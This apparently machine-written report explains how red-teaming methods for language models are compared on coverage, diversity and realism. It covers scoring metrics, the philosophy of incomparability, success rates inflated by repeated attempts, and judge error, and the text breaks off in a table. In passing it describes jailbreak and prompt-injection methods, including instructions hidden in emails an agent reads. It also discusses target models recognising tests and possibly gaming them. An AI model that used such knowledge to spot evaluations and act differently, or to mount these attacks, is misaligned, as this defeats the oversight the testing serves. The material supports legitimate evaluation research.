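# Ranking red-teaming methods on coverage, diversity and realism: dominance, weighted scores and priority orders

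## What is being ranked, and why is there no common scale?

Red teaming tests an AI system by trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. A tester might try to get a chatbot to write a fake news story, or check whether an AI agent with access to someone's email will follow a fraudster's instructions. The practice is older than AI. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, say it began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking, which security specialists and later AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic adopted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists red teaming among the established methods that could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents.

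### Methods, targets and judges

The target is the system being tested. A red-teaming method is a procedure, human or automated, that searches for inputs or situations that make the target behave unsafely. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether the target's response counts as a failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful.

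*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms mathematically for jailbreaking, the branch of red teaming that tries to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The target is a function that turns a prompt P into a response R. The judge takes P and R and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A method is a process that builds a set of transformations, each of which turns a plain harmful request into an attack. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, the ASR is the average of the judge's ones and zeros.

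Assigning those ones and zeros takes more judgment than it may seem. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responds to a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, but a human reader may well decide that it could not harm anyone.

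The same experiment can be used to rank target systems by how safe they are and red-teaming methods by how well they find failures. Wan and colleagues ran two attack methods against two language models and passed all 2,080 responses to eight automated judges. Every judge put the same method ahead, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The comparison of the two models was much less clear. Under the weaker method, six judges placed the models within a point of each other, and the other two disagreed about which was more vulnerable. An experiment can therefore give a clear result about methods and an unclear one about models. A high score also has opposite meanings in the two rankings, because it shows both that the method is effective and that the model is vulnerable.

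How complete a ranking of methods needs to be depends on what it is for. A developer with a few days before a release may be able to run only one method, and so needs to know only which ranks first. An evaluator who can run several needs a shortlist, but doesn't need to know the order within it. A researcher who wants to show that a new method is progress only needs to compare it with its predecessors.

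### Why the success rate does not settle the order

The field has long compared red-teaming methods by attack success rate (ASR) by default. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an ASR and 11 evaluate the diversity of the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical comparison to explain what success rates leave out. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Before calling the new treatment superior, a doctor would still want to know about side effects, and perhaps about cost and access.

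In red-teaming too, a method can have a high success rate but low diversity. In *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for running many methods side by side, the Mousetrap method succeeded in 97.5% of its attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but those attacks were much alike, with a diversity score of only 0.174. TreeAttack, which *OpenRT* places among the high-diversity methods, succeeded in 11%. A developer who ran only Mousetrap would learn mostly about one weakness.

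Three further qualities matter here. Each is a criterion, that is, one quality on which methods are compared, with a score for each method.

Coverage is the share of a predefined set of risk types, attack types or combinations of the two in which a method finds at least one failure. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tracks how many combinations of risk category and attack strategy its samples reach as it generates more of them. *AutoPI* (2026) cites Rainbow Teaming and Ferret as precedents, since both look for an attack for every cell of a predefined grid. Diversity is how much a method's findings differ from one another.

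Realism is how closely a test resembles what the target meets in real use. It matters because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. It can also conflict with a tester's other goals. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a similar amount of extra computing power in Petri, a tool in which one model audits another through a simulated scenario. The first refined each of the auditor's moves until it looked more like real use. The second let the auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the refined audits passed as more real than a genuine transcript in 28% of pairings, compared with 18% for even the most realistic branches of the long audits. But the most alarming branches of the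 long audits brought out more concerning behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend long audits for eliciting as much misbehaviour as possible, and refinement for testers who worry that the model is gaming the test.

Red-teaming methods can be judged on more than these three criteria. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six metrics for one method, including how severe the failures are and how reliably they recur. But three criteria are enough to produce every difficulty that a longer list would.

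### Five invented methods

The five methods in the table below and their scores are invented only to show how different rules treat the same results.

| Method | Coverage | Diversity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Coverage is the share of 100 risk cells in which the method produced a confirmed failure, so A found failures in 80 of them. Diversity is the mean distance between successful attacks, so a larger number means less repetition. Realism is the share of pairings in which the test is judged more real than a genuine transcript. Higher is better in every column. For now, this report assumes that the scores are exact and come from the same target.

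An ordering is complete if, for every pair of methods, it ranks one above the other or ties them. Each criterion on its own gives a complete ordering with a different winner: coverage gives A, B, E, D, C; diversity gives C, A, E, B, D; and realism gives B, C, E, A, D.

An ordering is partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose an evaluator places one method above another only if it ranks higher in all three columns. Five methods make ten pairs, and this rule settles three of them, because A, B and E each rank above D in every column. The other seven pairs remain unranked. The three settled pairs still narrow the possible rankings, since only 30 of the 120 ways to order five methods put D below A, B and E.

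An ordering is transitive if, whenever X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is also above Z. Without transitivity, there may be no way to list the methods from best to worst, and some natural ranking procedures lack it. For example, an evaluator might compare methods two at a time and prefer whichever wins on more criteria. If A beats B on coverage and diversity, B beats C on coverage and realism, and C beats A on diversity and realism, the comparisons form a cycle.

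An open pair is not a tie. When the evaluator requires all columns to agree, C is open against both A and D. If "open" meant "equally good", A and D would each be as good as C and therefore as good as each other, but A beats D in every column.

### No common unit, and no ranking

The columns in the table do not share a scale, even though every entry lies between 0 and 1. An increase of 0.10 in coverage means ten more risk cells with a confirmed failure, while the same increase in realism means that the test is judged the more real of the two in one more pairing out of ten. Neither measurement determines how many risk cells that gain in realism is worth.

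Values that lack a common unit in this way are incommensurable. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang recommends reserving that word for values that no single cardinal scale can measure. A cardinal scale expresses differences in units, as a yardstick does. Incomparability is a separate claim and chiefly concerns the options that have the values. Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and nothing else affirmative is true about how they compare.

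Philosophers use the two words inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that Joseph Raz, whose work shaped the modern debate, uses them interchangeably, and the entry itself calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's usage suits red teaming better because it lets us call the criteria incommensurable without prejudging whether anyone can rank the methods.

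A ranking does not require a common unit. In her *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on the subject, Chang points out that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. In the table, method A is better than method D on all three criteria, so it ranks higher, although no one can say by how much overall.

Conflicting criteria do not by themselves make two methods incomparable either. A sixth method might score 0.41 on coverage, 0.05 on diversity and 0.01 on realism. It would cover one more risk cell than C, but its attacks would be nearly identical to each other and would almost never pass as real. An evaluator who cared at all about diversity and realism would readily prefer C. Chang calls such cases nominal-notable comparisons because they compare a very poor example of one quality with a fine example of another. She uses them to argue that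 options can be comparable even when each is better in some respect.

She also insists that every comparison is made with respect to something. One stick can be longer than another, but not simply "greater". Likewise, "A is a better method than C" is incomplete until someone says what the method is for.

The small-improvement argument tries to show that, for some of the harder pairs, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. In an example from Raz, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) sets out the steps for a similar choice, in which the improvement is an extra $1,000 in salary.

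The argument carries over to methods A and C. Suppose an evaluator has a definite purpose and, after careful thought, judges neither method better for it. Suppose A then finds a failure in one more risk cell, which raises its coverage to 0.81 and makes it better than the old A. If the old A and C had been equally good, the improved A would also be better than C. But the evaluator may deny that it is, since one cell in a hundred seems too little to decide between broad findings and varied ones. In that case the old A and C were not equally good, even though neither was better.

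Philosophers dispute whether A and C are therefore incomparable. Donald Regan objects that very different options are hard to judge, so one may be better without our knowing which. Chang replies that a drinker who finds that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better is surely not ignorant of a hidden fact about her own taste. This reply is weaker for red teaming, because an evaluator doesn't have the same authority over which method is better. Which method would have found the failures that later harm users is a matter of fact, and the evaluator may lack the evidence to know it.

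In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) also argues that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than". If "better than" is vague here, it would be neither true nor false that A is better than C. Chang herself thinks such options can be comparable, because they can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

The appropriate response depends on the diagnosis. Ignorance calls for more testing, and vagueness for a more precise statement of what the method is for. If A and C are on a par, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that choosing either may be justified.

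### Compensation

Sometimes a pair is left unranked because of the comparison rule, whatever the truth about how the options compare. Chang gives the case of two people whose levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one state of affairs and 9 and 10 in another. If weighing one person's gain against the other's loss is not allowed, the two states are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 makes that state better than the first. The same is true of methods A and E when the evaluator requires all columns to agree. They are currently unranked, but raising A's realism from 0.10 to 0.16 would put A ahead, because it would then match E on realism and beat it on coverage and diversity.

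That evaluator rules out compensation, which means letting a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. Compared with B, method A finds failures in 20 more risk cells and has more varied attacks, but its tests pass as real far less often. An evaluator who allows compensation can ask whether those gains are large enough to make up for the lower realism, while one who rules it out will hold that no number of extra cells could be. Chang describes the same disagreement about values in general. Some philosophers hold that a thrilling job in a distant city cannot make up for the loss of one's friends, even if taking the job is the better choice. There are also positions in between, on which one value outranks any amount of another only above some threshold.

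Three candidate rules for turning the table into an ordering differ in whether a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. Pareto dominance places one method above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A weighted score ranks methods by the weighted sum of their criterion scores, so the weights determine how large a gain on one criterion must be to offset a loss on another. A lexicographic ordering ranks methods by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties.

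## What do published scores for coverage, diversity and realism measure?

Dominance, weighted scores and priority orders all start from a table of each method's scores for coverage, diversity and realism. Two studies that both report "coverage" or "diversity" may have measured different things, and some of these differences change which method ranks higher.

### Coverage and the choice of grid

Researchers usually measure coverage with a grid. One axis lists kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play or slang. Each finding goes into the cell for its harm and style, and coverage is the share of cells filled.

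Coverage gives a cell with a borderline finding the same credit as a cell with a flagrant one. The QD-Score (short for "quality-diversity") also takes the strength of the findings into account. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give its general form, which adds up the best score in each cell:

QD-Score = Σ (highest score in the cell), over all filled cells

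Suppose a grid has six cells, and three of them contain findings, with best scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Coverage is 50% and the QD-Score is 1.8. Another finding in the first cell wouldn't change coverage, and would raise the QD-Score only if it scored above 0.9. The QD-Score equals the number of cells, times coverage, times the average best score in the filled cells (here 6 × 0.5 × 0.6), so it can rise because the findings got stronger or because more cells are filled.

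Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) used both measures in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* to compare ways of generating attacks. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, assigned each response to a risk category and scored it by the probability that it was unsafe. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 labelled the attack styles.

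Their own method, QDRT, trains four attacker models and rewards each one for a successful attack in a requested cell. They compared it with two other ways of training an attacker. REINFORCE mainly rewards unsafe responses, and GFlowNets samples attacks in proportion to their reward. They also ran Rainbow Teaming and its refinement, Ruby Teaming, which improve individual prompts without training an attacker. The table gives coverage and then the QD-Score for each of three target models.

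| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, Ruby Teaming and REINFORCE filled the same share of the grid, but REINFORCE had a higher QD-Score because its best attacks were more likely to draw an unsafe response. On Gemma-2-9B, Ruby Teaming filled more of the grid than GFlowNets but had a slightly lower QD-Score, although the difference in QD-Score is smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

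QDRT came first on both measures for every target. Part of its lead arises because Wang and colleagues trained its attackers on the same grid they used for scoring. Even without reinforcement learning, telling one fine-tuned attacker which cell to aim for raised its coverage on Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 75%.

In this study, a cell counts as filled once any prompt lands in it, even if the prompt doesn't cause a failure. Wang and colleagues' starting benchmark prompts filled 12% of the grid on Gemma-2-9B, or about 18 cells, with a QD-Score of 2.2. The best scores in those cells therefore averaged about 0.12, so the target probably handled most of these prompts safely. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* is stricter and counts a category only if its highest score passes a threshold. The coverage column for the invented methods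 A to E is similarly strict because it requires a confirmed failure.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on GPT-4.1's style labels. They had a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the attacks from the three trained methods and recomputed the QD-Scores. QDRT fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 93.9 to 91.9 on Gemma-2-9B and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. REINFORCE and GFlowNets also scored lower, and the order of the three methods stayed the same on every target.

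This makes it unlikely that the lead comes from quirks in GPT-4.1's labelling. But the check kept the same safety scores, which came from Llama-Guard-3. Llama-Guard-3 also supplied the training reward, so some of QDRT's lead could still come from that classifier's mistakes. The check also kept the same grid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another list of styles could change the size of the cells and the absolute QD-Scores, and they leave a systematic study of this to future work.

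The choice of grid can change the order of methods as well as their scores. Take three risk categories (fraud, privacy and elections), two styles (role play and slang) and three languages. One method works only in English, where it succeeds with role play in all three categories and with slang in fraud. Another works only with role play, but in every category and language. The first method covers more of a grid of categories and styles (4 of 6 cells, against 3), but the second covers more when the grid also includes languages (9 of 18 cells, against 4).

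| Grid | Cells | English-only method | Role-play method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| Category × style | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |
| Category × style × language | 18 | 4 (22%) | 9 (50%) |

The findings are the same in every row. The methods tie on the coarsest grid, the English-only method leads on the middle one, and the role-play method leads on the finest.

Published coverage scores also depend on how finely attacks are classified. *AutoPI* studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. It sorts successful attacks into 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's full search and a rival called PIMiner both reached all 6 classes, so both would have perfect coverage if only classes were reported. But the full search covered 31 techniques and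 78 sub-techniques, while PIMiner covered 22 and 48.

The first 500 successful attacks in *AutoRedClaw*, which tests personal AI assistants with long-term memory, covered all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies. They covered just over 95 of the 108 possible combinations of category and strategy when the malicious instruction was already in the assistant's memory, and just over 65 when the attack first had to put it there. Full coverage is easier to reach when the categories are few and broad, so the full coverage reported in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming*, which uses only six broad categories, is less impressive than it sounds.

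On a very fine grid, low coverage may reflect the number of tests more than the method. Lin and colleagues point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes. AutoRedClaw also distinguishes 2 attack stages and 5 places where an assistant stores information. Crossing all four lists gives 1,080 cells, and AutoRedClaw's 330-case benchmark could fill less than a third of them.

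Splitting a category into more parts also gives it more influence on the score, even if nobody has judged it more important. In AutoPI's taxonomy, social engineering and scenario framing are both classes, so each makes up one sixth of the score at the class level. But social engineering has 32 sub-techniques and scenario framing has 13, so at the finest level their shares are 24% and 10%.

Researchers must also decide whether one finding can fill several cells. Wang and colleagues put each attack into its single most likely cell, while AutoPI credits an attack with every technique that its labellers detect. In a small test on a second benchmark, eight successful attacks by PIMiner together showed about 17 techniques on average, while eight by AutoPI's full search showed about nine. PIMiner's coverage was higher there mostly because each of its attacks combined about five techniques.

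### Diversity as distance between findings

A diversity score compares a method's findings with each other, usually by their wording or a numerical representation of their meaning. It doesn't require a list of categories.

Self-BLEU works on wording. It builds on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that checks how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. In its usual form, BLEU combines the matching shares for sequences of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄) with a penalty B for texts that are shorter than the references:

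BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Self-BLEU treats each of a method's N attacks as the text and the others as the references, then takes the average:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(attack i, all other attacks)

A lower self-BLEU means less repetition, but a method can lower it by rewording one trick again and again. Attacks that open with the same long paragraph have a high self-BLEU even if they exploit different weaknesses.

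Mean pairwise cosine distance is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each attack into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With n attacks and vectors e₁ to eₙ, the measure is:

Diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), over all pairs of attacks

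Both *OpenRT* and the invented table measure diversity in this way. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how many different kinds of attack there are. Suppose one method produces 100 attacks of two unrelated kinds, 50 of each, and the attacks within each kind are identical. The mean distance is 0.505. A second method would get the same score if it produced 100 attacks that all differ, with a distance of 0.505 between every pair.

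The Vendi score separates these two methods. To calculate it, a researcher writes the cosine similarities between all n attacks into a square matrix, divides the matrix by n and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. Then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of distinct attacks. It is 1 if all the attacks are identical and n if they are all unrelated. In the example, the first method has a Vendi score of 2 and the second about 20.

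The Vendi score has weaknesses too. Its maximum is the number of attacks, so a method can score higher just by having more successes. *AutoPI* therefore compares methods on samples of equal size. The score also rises little for rare finds. If 99 of 100 attacks are identical and the last is unrelated to them, the Vendi score is only about 1.06 and the mean cosine distance is 0.02, even though the last attack may be the failure that most needs fixing. In a coverage score, that attack would count as a full cell.

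Both embedding measures also depend on what is embedded. Before embedding an attack, AutoPI replaces the attacker's goal with a placeholder, so that two attacks don't count as different merely because one is meant to obtain a password and the other a payment. Even then, the comparison depends on the embedding model. Over all scenarios, AutoPI's full search and PIMiner scored about the same with one model, but PIMiner scored higher with another. Superficial edits can also inflate the distances, so AutoPI uses the distances only to check its coverage results. Lin and colleagues note that, in quality-diversity methods generally, a varied set of solutions doesn't guarantee varied behaviour.

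#### The diversity scores in OpenRT

*OpenRT*, from January 2026, implements 37 methods and reports success rates on 20 target models, but its diversity scores all come from one target, GPT-5.2. Methods don't have to give up success to gain diversity, although the contrast between the successful but repetitive Mousetrap and the more varied TreeAttack might suggest that they do. A method called EvoSynth succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on GPT-5.2 and had a diversity of 0.820, the highest diversity score that *OpenRT* quotes.

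Rainbow Teaming is meant to produce varied attacks, yet OpenRT puts its diversity below 0.001 and describes its prompts as virtually identical. Its success rate on GPT-5.2 was 0.5%. All the success rates in OpenRT's results are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 attempts per method, so Rainbow Teaming probably had one success. OpenRT calculates diversity only over successful attacks. With a single success, there are no pairs to compare and the formula divides by zero, so the reported value may be a default rather than a measurement.

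A shortage of successes can't explain all of OpenRT's low diversity scores, though. JOOD and CS-DJ succeeded in 65.0% and 15.0% of attempts, or roughly 130 and 30 times, yet their diversity scores are also below 0.001. Both attack through images. If OpenRT embedded only the text of their prompts, its diversity scores would not reflect any variety in the images.

HADES, a third image-based method, has a diversity of 0.604 and a success rate of 0.0%. This is impossible under OpenRT's definition of diversity, which excludes failed attempts, so the calculation must have included them for at least some methods. If it included them for Rainbow Teaming, the low score could reflect real repetition in OpenRT's version of the method.

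Either way, the figure is poor evidence that Rainbow Teaming lacks variety in general. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the method filled between 40% and 66% of a 154-cell grid, which it could hardly have done with nearly identical prompts. In OpenRT's own tests, it succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so there would have been plenty of pairs to compare for that target.

*OpenRT* also brings its measures together in a single expression for what an ideal method would achieve:

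Objective ~ ASR↑ + Diversity↑ + Cost↓ + PPL↓

The arrows show whether higher or lower values are better, and PPL stands for perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. The expression has no weights or units, and OpenRT presents it as a concept rather than a calculation. Adding up the raw numbers would rank the methods almost entirely by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they used. GPTFuzzer used the most, at 9.44 million, while the quoted diversity scores all lie between 0 and 0.82.

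### Realism: predictable text, voiced suspicion and comparison with real use

Perplexity is the easiest of the realism-related measures to calculate. A language model reads a prompt of n tokens and gives a probability p for each one, based on the tokens before it. Then:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token j, given the earlier tokens))

A text's perplexity would be 10 if the model gave every token in it a probability of one in ten. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. In OpenRT's tests on GPT-5.2, average perplexity ranged from 4.18 for SeqAR to 412.15 for FlipAttack, which scrambles characters.

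OpenRT uses perplexity to measure stealth, because some defences filter out prompts that look like gibberish. This is sensible, but low perplexity shows that text is predictable, not that a test is realistic. CodeAttack, which wraps its requests in program code, ranks among the stealthiest methods with a perplexity of only 5.43. A well-written email asking an AI agent to hide a fraud at an obviously fictional company would also have low perplexity, but the agent might still recognise it as a test. A real customer's hurried message could have high perplexity because it is full of typing errors.

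The other two measures concern what the target can recognise. A judge can check the target's output for voiced suspicion, meaning any remark that the situation might be a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues have two judge models rate this from 1 to 10 and average their ratings. They treat voiced suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may realise it is being tested without saying so.

The realism column in the invented table reports the realism win rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues measure it by giving a fresh instance of the target two transcripts, one from a test and one from genuine use, and asking which is more realistic. This gives something closer to an upper bound on the target's awareness of being tested, because the target is asked to compare the transcripts and has a genuine example to compare with. An ordinary test provides neither the question nor the example, so the target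 may miss clues that it would find in the comparison.

The two bounds can be far apart. If the model recognises a share a of the tests and guesses at random on the rest, the tests win (1 − a)/2 of the pairings. With standard settings of the auditing tool Petri, tests of GPT-5.5 won only 1% of pairings, which would make a 98%. Yet GPT-5.5 very rarely voiced suspicion, so its awareness during the tests themselves could lie almost anywhere between the two bounds.

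The same standard audits won 2% of pairings with Claude Opus 4.8 as the target, 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The realism win rate therefore depends on the target as well as the test, so one method may need a different score for each target.

Neither bound is strict. Models sometimes voice suspicion in genuine use, and a transcript can lose a comparison for reasons unrelated to testing. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides a useful baseline for both. Lim and Neo took real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut each one off partway and had an auditor model continue it as a test. A separate judge model, rather than the target, compared the results with 30 other real sessions.

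The original sessions won only 43% of these comparisons, even though they were entirely genuine. The continued sessions won 42%, and tests an auditor built from scratch won 29%. About 92% of the variation among the continued sessions came from which real session they started with, and almost none came from the target or the behaviour under test. Targets seemed unsure whether the situation was real in five of 900 continued sessions, and never said outright that it was a test. They seemed similarly unsure in one of 100 untouched real sessions.

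A test that no one could tell from real use would win about half of its pairings, so method B's realism score of 0.25 in the invented table is about halfway to that level. A coverage score of 0.25 would be only a quarter of the way to a full grid.

Lim and Neo use a separate judge, which puts all targets on the same footing and so helps when comparing methods. But the judge's scores provide less information about what a particular target would notice, so they are weaker evidence about whether that target could be gaming the test.

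### Counting the same quality twice

Coverage and diversity both tend to rise when a method finds a new kind of attack, and researchers don't always separate the two. Wang and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of diversity, and AutoPI calls its coverage score "technique diversity".

*AutoPI*'s results show how much the measures overlap. The table compares samples of 98 successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B. The full sweep and the short sweep are AutoPI's searches through its taxonomy, and the seed search repeatedly refines one ready-made attack. The other three are competing methods.

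| Method | Techniques covered | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| Short sweep | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| Seed search | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

The six methods form 15 pairs. The two embedding measures, cosine distance and the Vendi score, rank 13 of these pairs the same way. One pair is tied on the Vendi score, and only the short sweep and the seed search are ranked in opposite orders. Coverage and cosine distance rank 11 pairs the same way. So a second embedding measure adds very little information to the first, and coverage adds somewhat more.

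Coverage and diversity do differ, however. The benchmark's fixed attack is a single text that succeeded in 98 scenarios. It combines several techniques, so it covers five of the 34 techniques and three of the six classes, but its cosine distance is 0 because all 98 copies are identical. The seed search covers the fewest techniques in the table, but its wording is more varied than that of AutoDojo or Climbing the Hill.

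Coverage is one of the factors in the QD-Score, so the two measures overlap. Wang and colleagues report that QDRT improved coverage by 27.63% and the QD-Score by 25.97%, but these are largely the same improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average best score per filled cell was about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets, so QDRT's whole lead in QD-Score came from filling more cells.

Listing overlapping measures as separate criteria can change a ranking. In the invented table, an evaluator who counts wins puts method B ahead of method C by two to one, because C leads only on diversity. If the evaluator adds columns for the Vendi score and self-BLEU, and C does better on both, C wins by three to two. The evaluator has learned nothing new about coverage or realism, but three of the five columns now measure diversity. Realism would likewise get extra weight if it appeared twice, once as voiced suspicion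 and once as a win rate.

An evaluator can test whether two columns count the same thing twice by asking whether someone who knew one score would still have a reason to care about the other. This is a better test than correlation alone, because two qualities may rise together across the methods in one study and still matter for different reasons, as height and reach do in basketball players. Someone who wants to know both which harms remain untested and whether a defence would have to block one pattern or many has a reason to look at both coverage and diversity. They can keep the two separate by defining coverage over risk categories alone and measuring diversity among the attacks within each category. If attack style is already an axis of the coverage grid, the coverage score includes part of what diversity measures, and adding a diversity column counts that part twice.

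## When can two methods' scores be compared at all?

If one method's success rate is 0.65 and another's is 0.40, calling the first more effective is a claim about attacks beyond the ones in the experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, and ask when two such estimates can be compared.

A threat model defines that probability by specifying which responses count as unsafe, which harmful goals attackers might have, and what resources and access they have. An experiment uses a judge in place of the definition of an unsafe response, and a list of harmful requests in place of the full range of goals.

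According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that the scores measure those quantities well. A trial would lack it if everyone who moved away were recorded as a survivor.

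Enrolling more patients would solve neither problem. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper on comparing automated machine-learning tools, similarly argues that a statistically significant result doesn't show that the researchers estimated the quantity they wanted.

### Repeated attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two methods, Generation Exploitation and GCG, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The inventors of Generation Exploitation reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

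For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses, 8 under each of 49 settings of the target. A scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG collected one response per request. So Generation Exploitation's 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

If every try has the same independent chance p of success, then:

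P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try works with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of K = 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A method that gets 392 tries at a request will therefore almost certainly be scored as succeeding, while a method that gets one try has a 1% chance. GCG generates 500 candidate attacks during its search, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of those candidates worked.

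The average success rate per try isn't enough to correct for this. Suppose two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The average is 0.2, whether success is measured per try or as at least one hit in 49 tries. If each of the ten requests instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the average per try is again 0.2, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reran the experiment. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the target's responses became more random. The extra randomness gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, and repeated tries turned that small chance into a large one.

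Simply repeating a request can therefore rival an elaborate method. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large study of 17 methods and sent each one, unmodified, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat with very random sampling. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original study reported a rate of 88% for its best method on that model, with about 50 tries, and below 60% for most of the others. The two experiments used different judges, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a method that needs 50 tries should get credit for its technique only if it beats 50 plain repetitions.

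A change of budget can reverse the order of two methods. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two methods, rewriting and DeepInception, on Vicuna-7B. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each could generate at most five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, which would show where one method overtakes the other.

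Some studies use "attack success rate" for other quantities. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if every attempt succeeds, because it measures how reliable an attack is. For a request with an even chance of success on each of ten independent tries, the expected rate is 50% by the *PersonaTeaming* definition and 0.1% by that of *The Great Pretender*. If one success in ten tries were enough, the rate would be 99.9%.

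### Judge error

Two methods with equal budgets can still have misleading scores if the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single responses, the expected score is:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

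Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| Target | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
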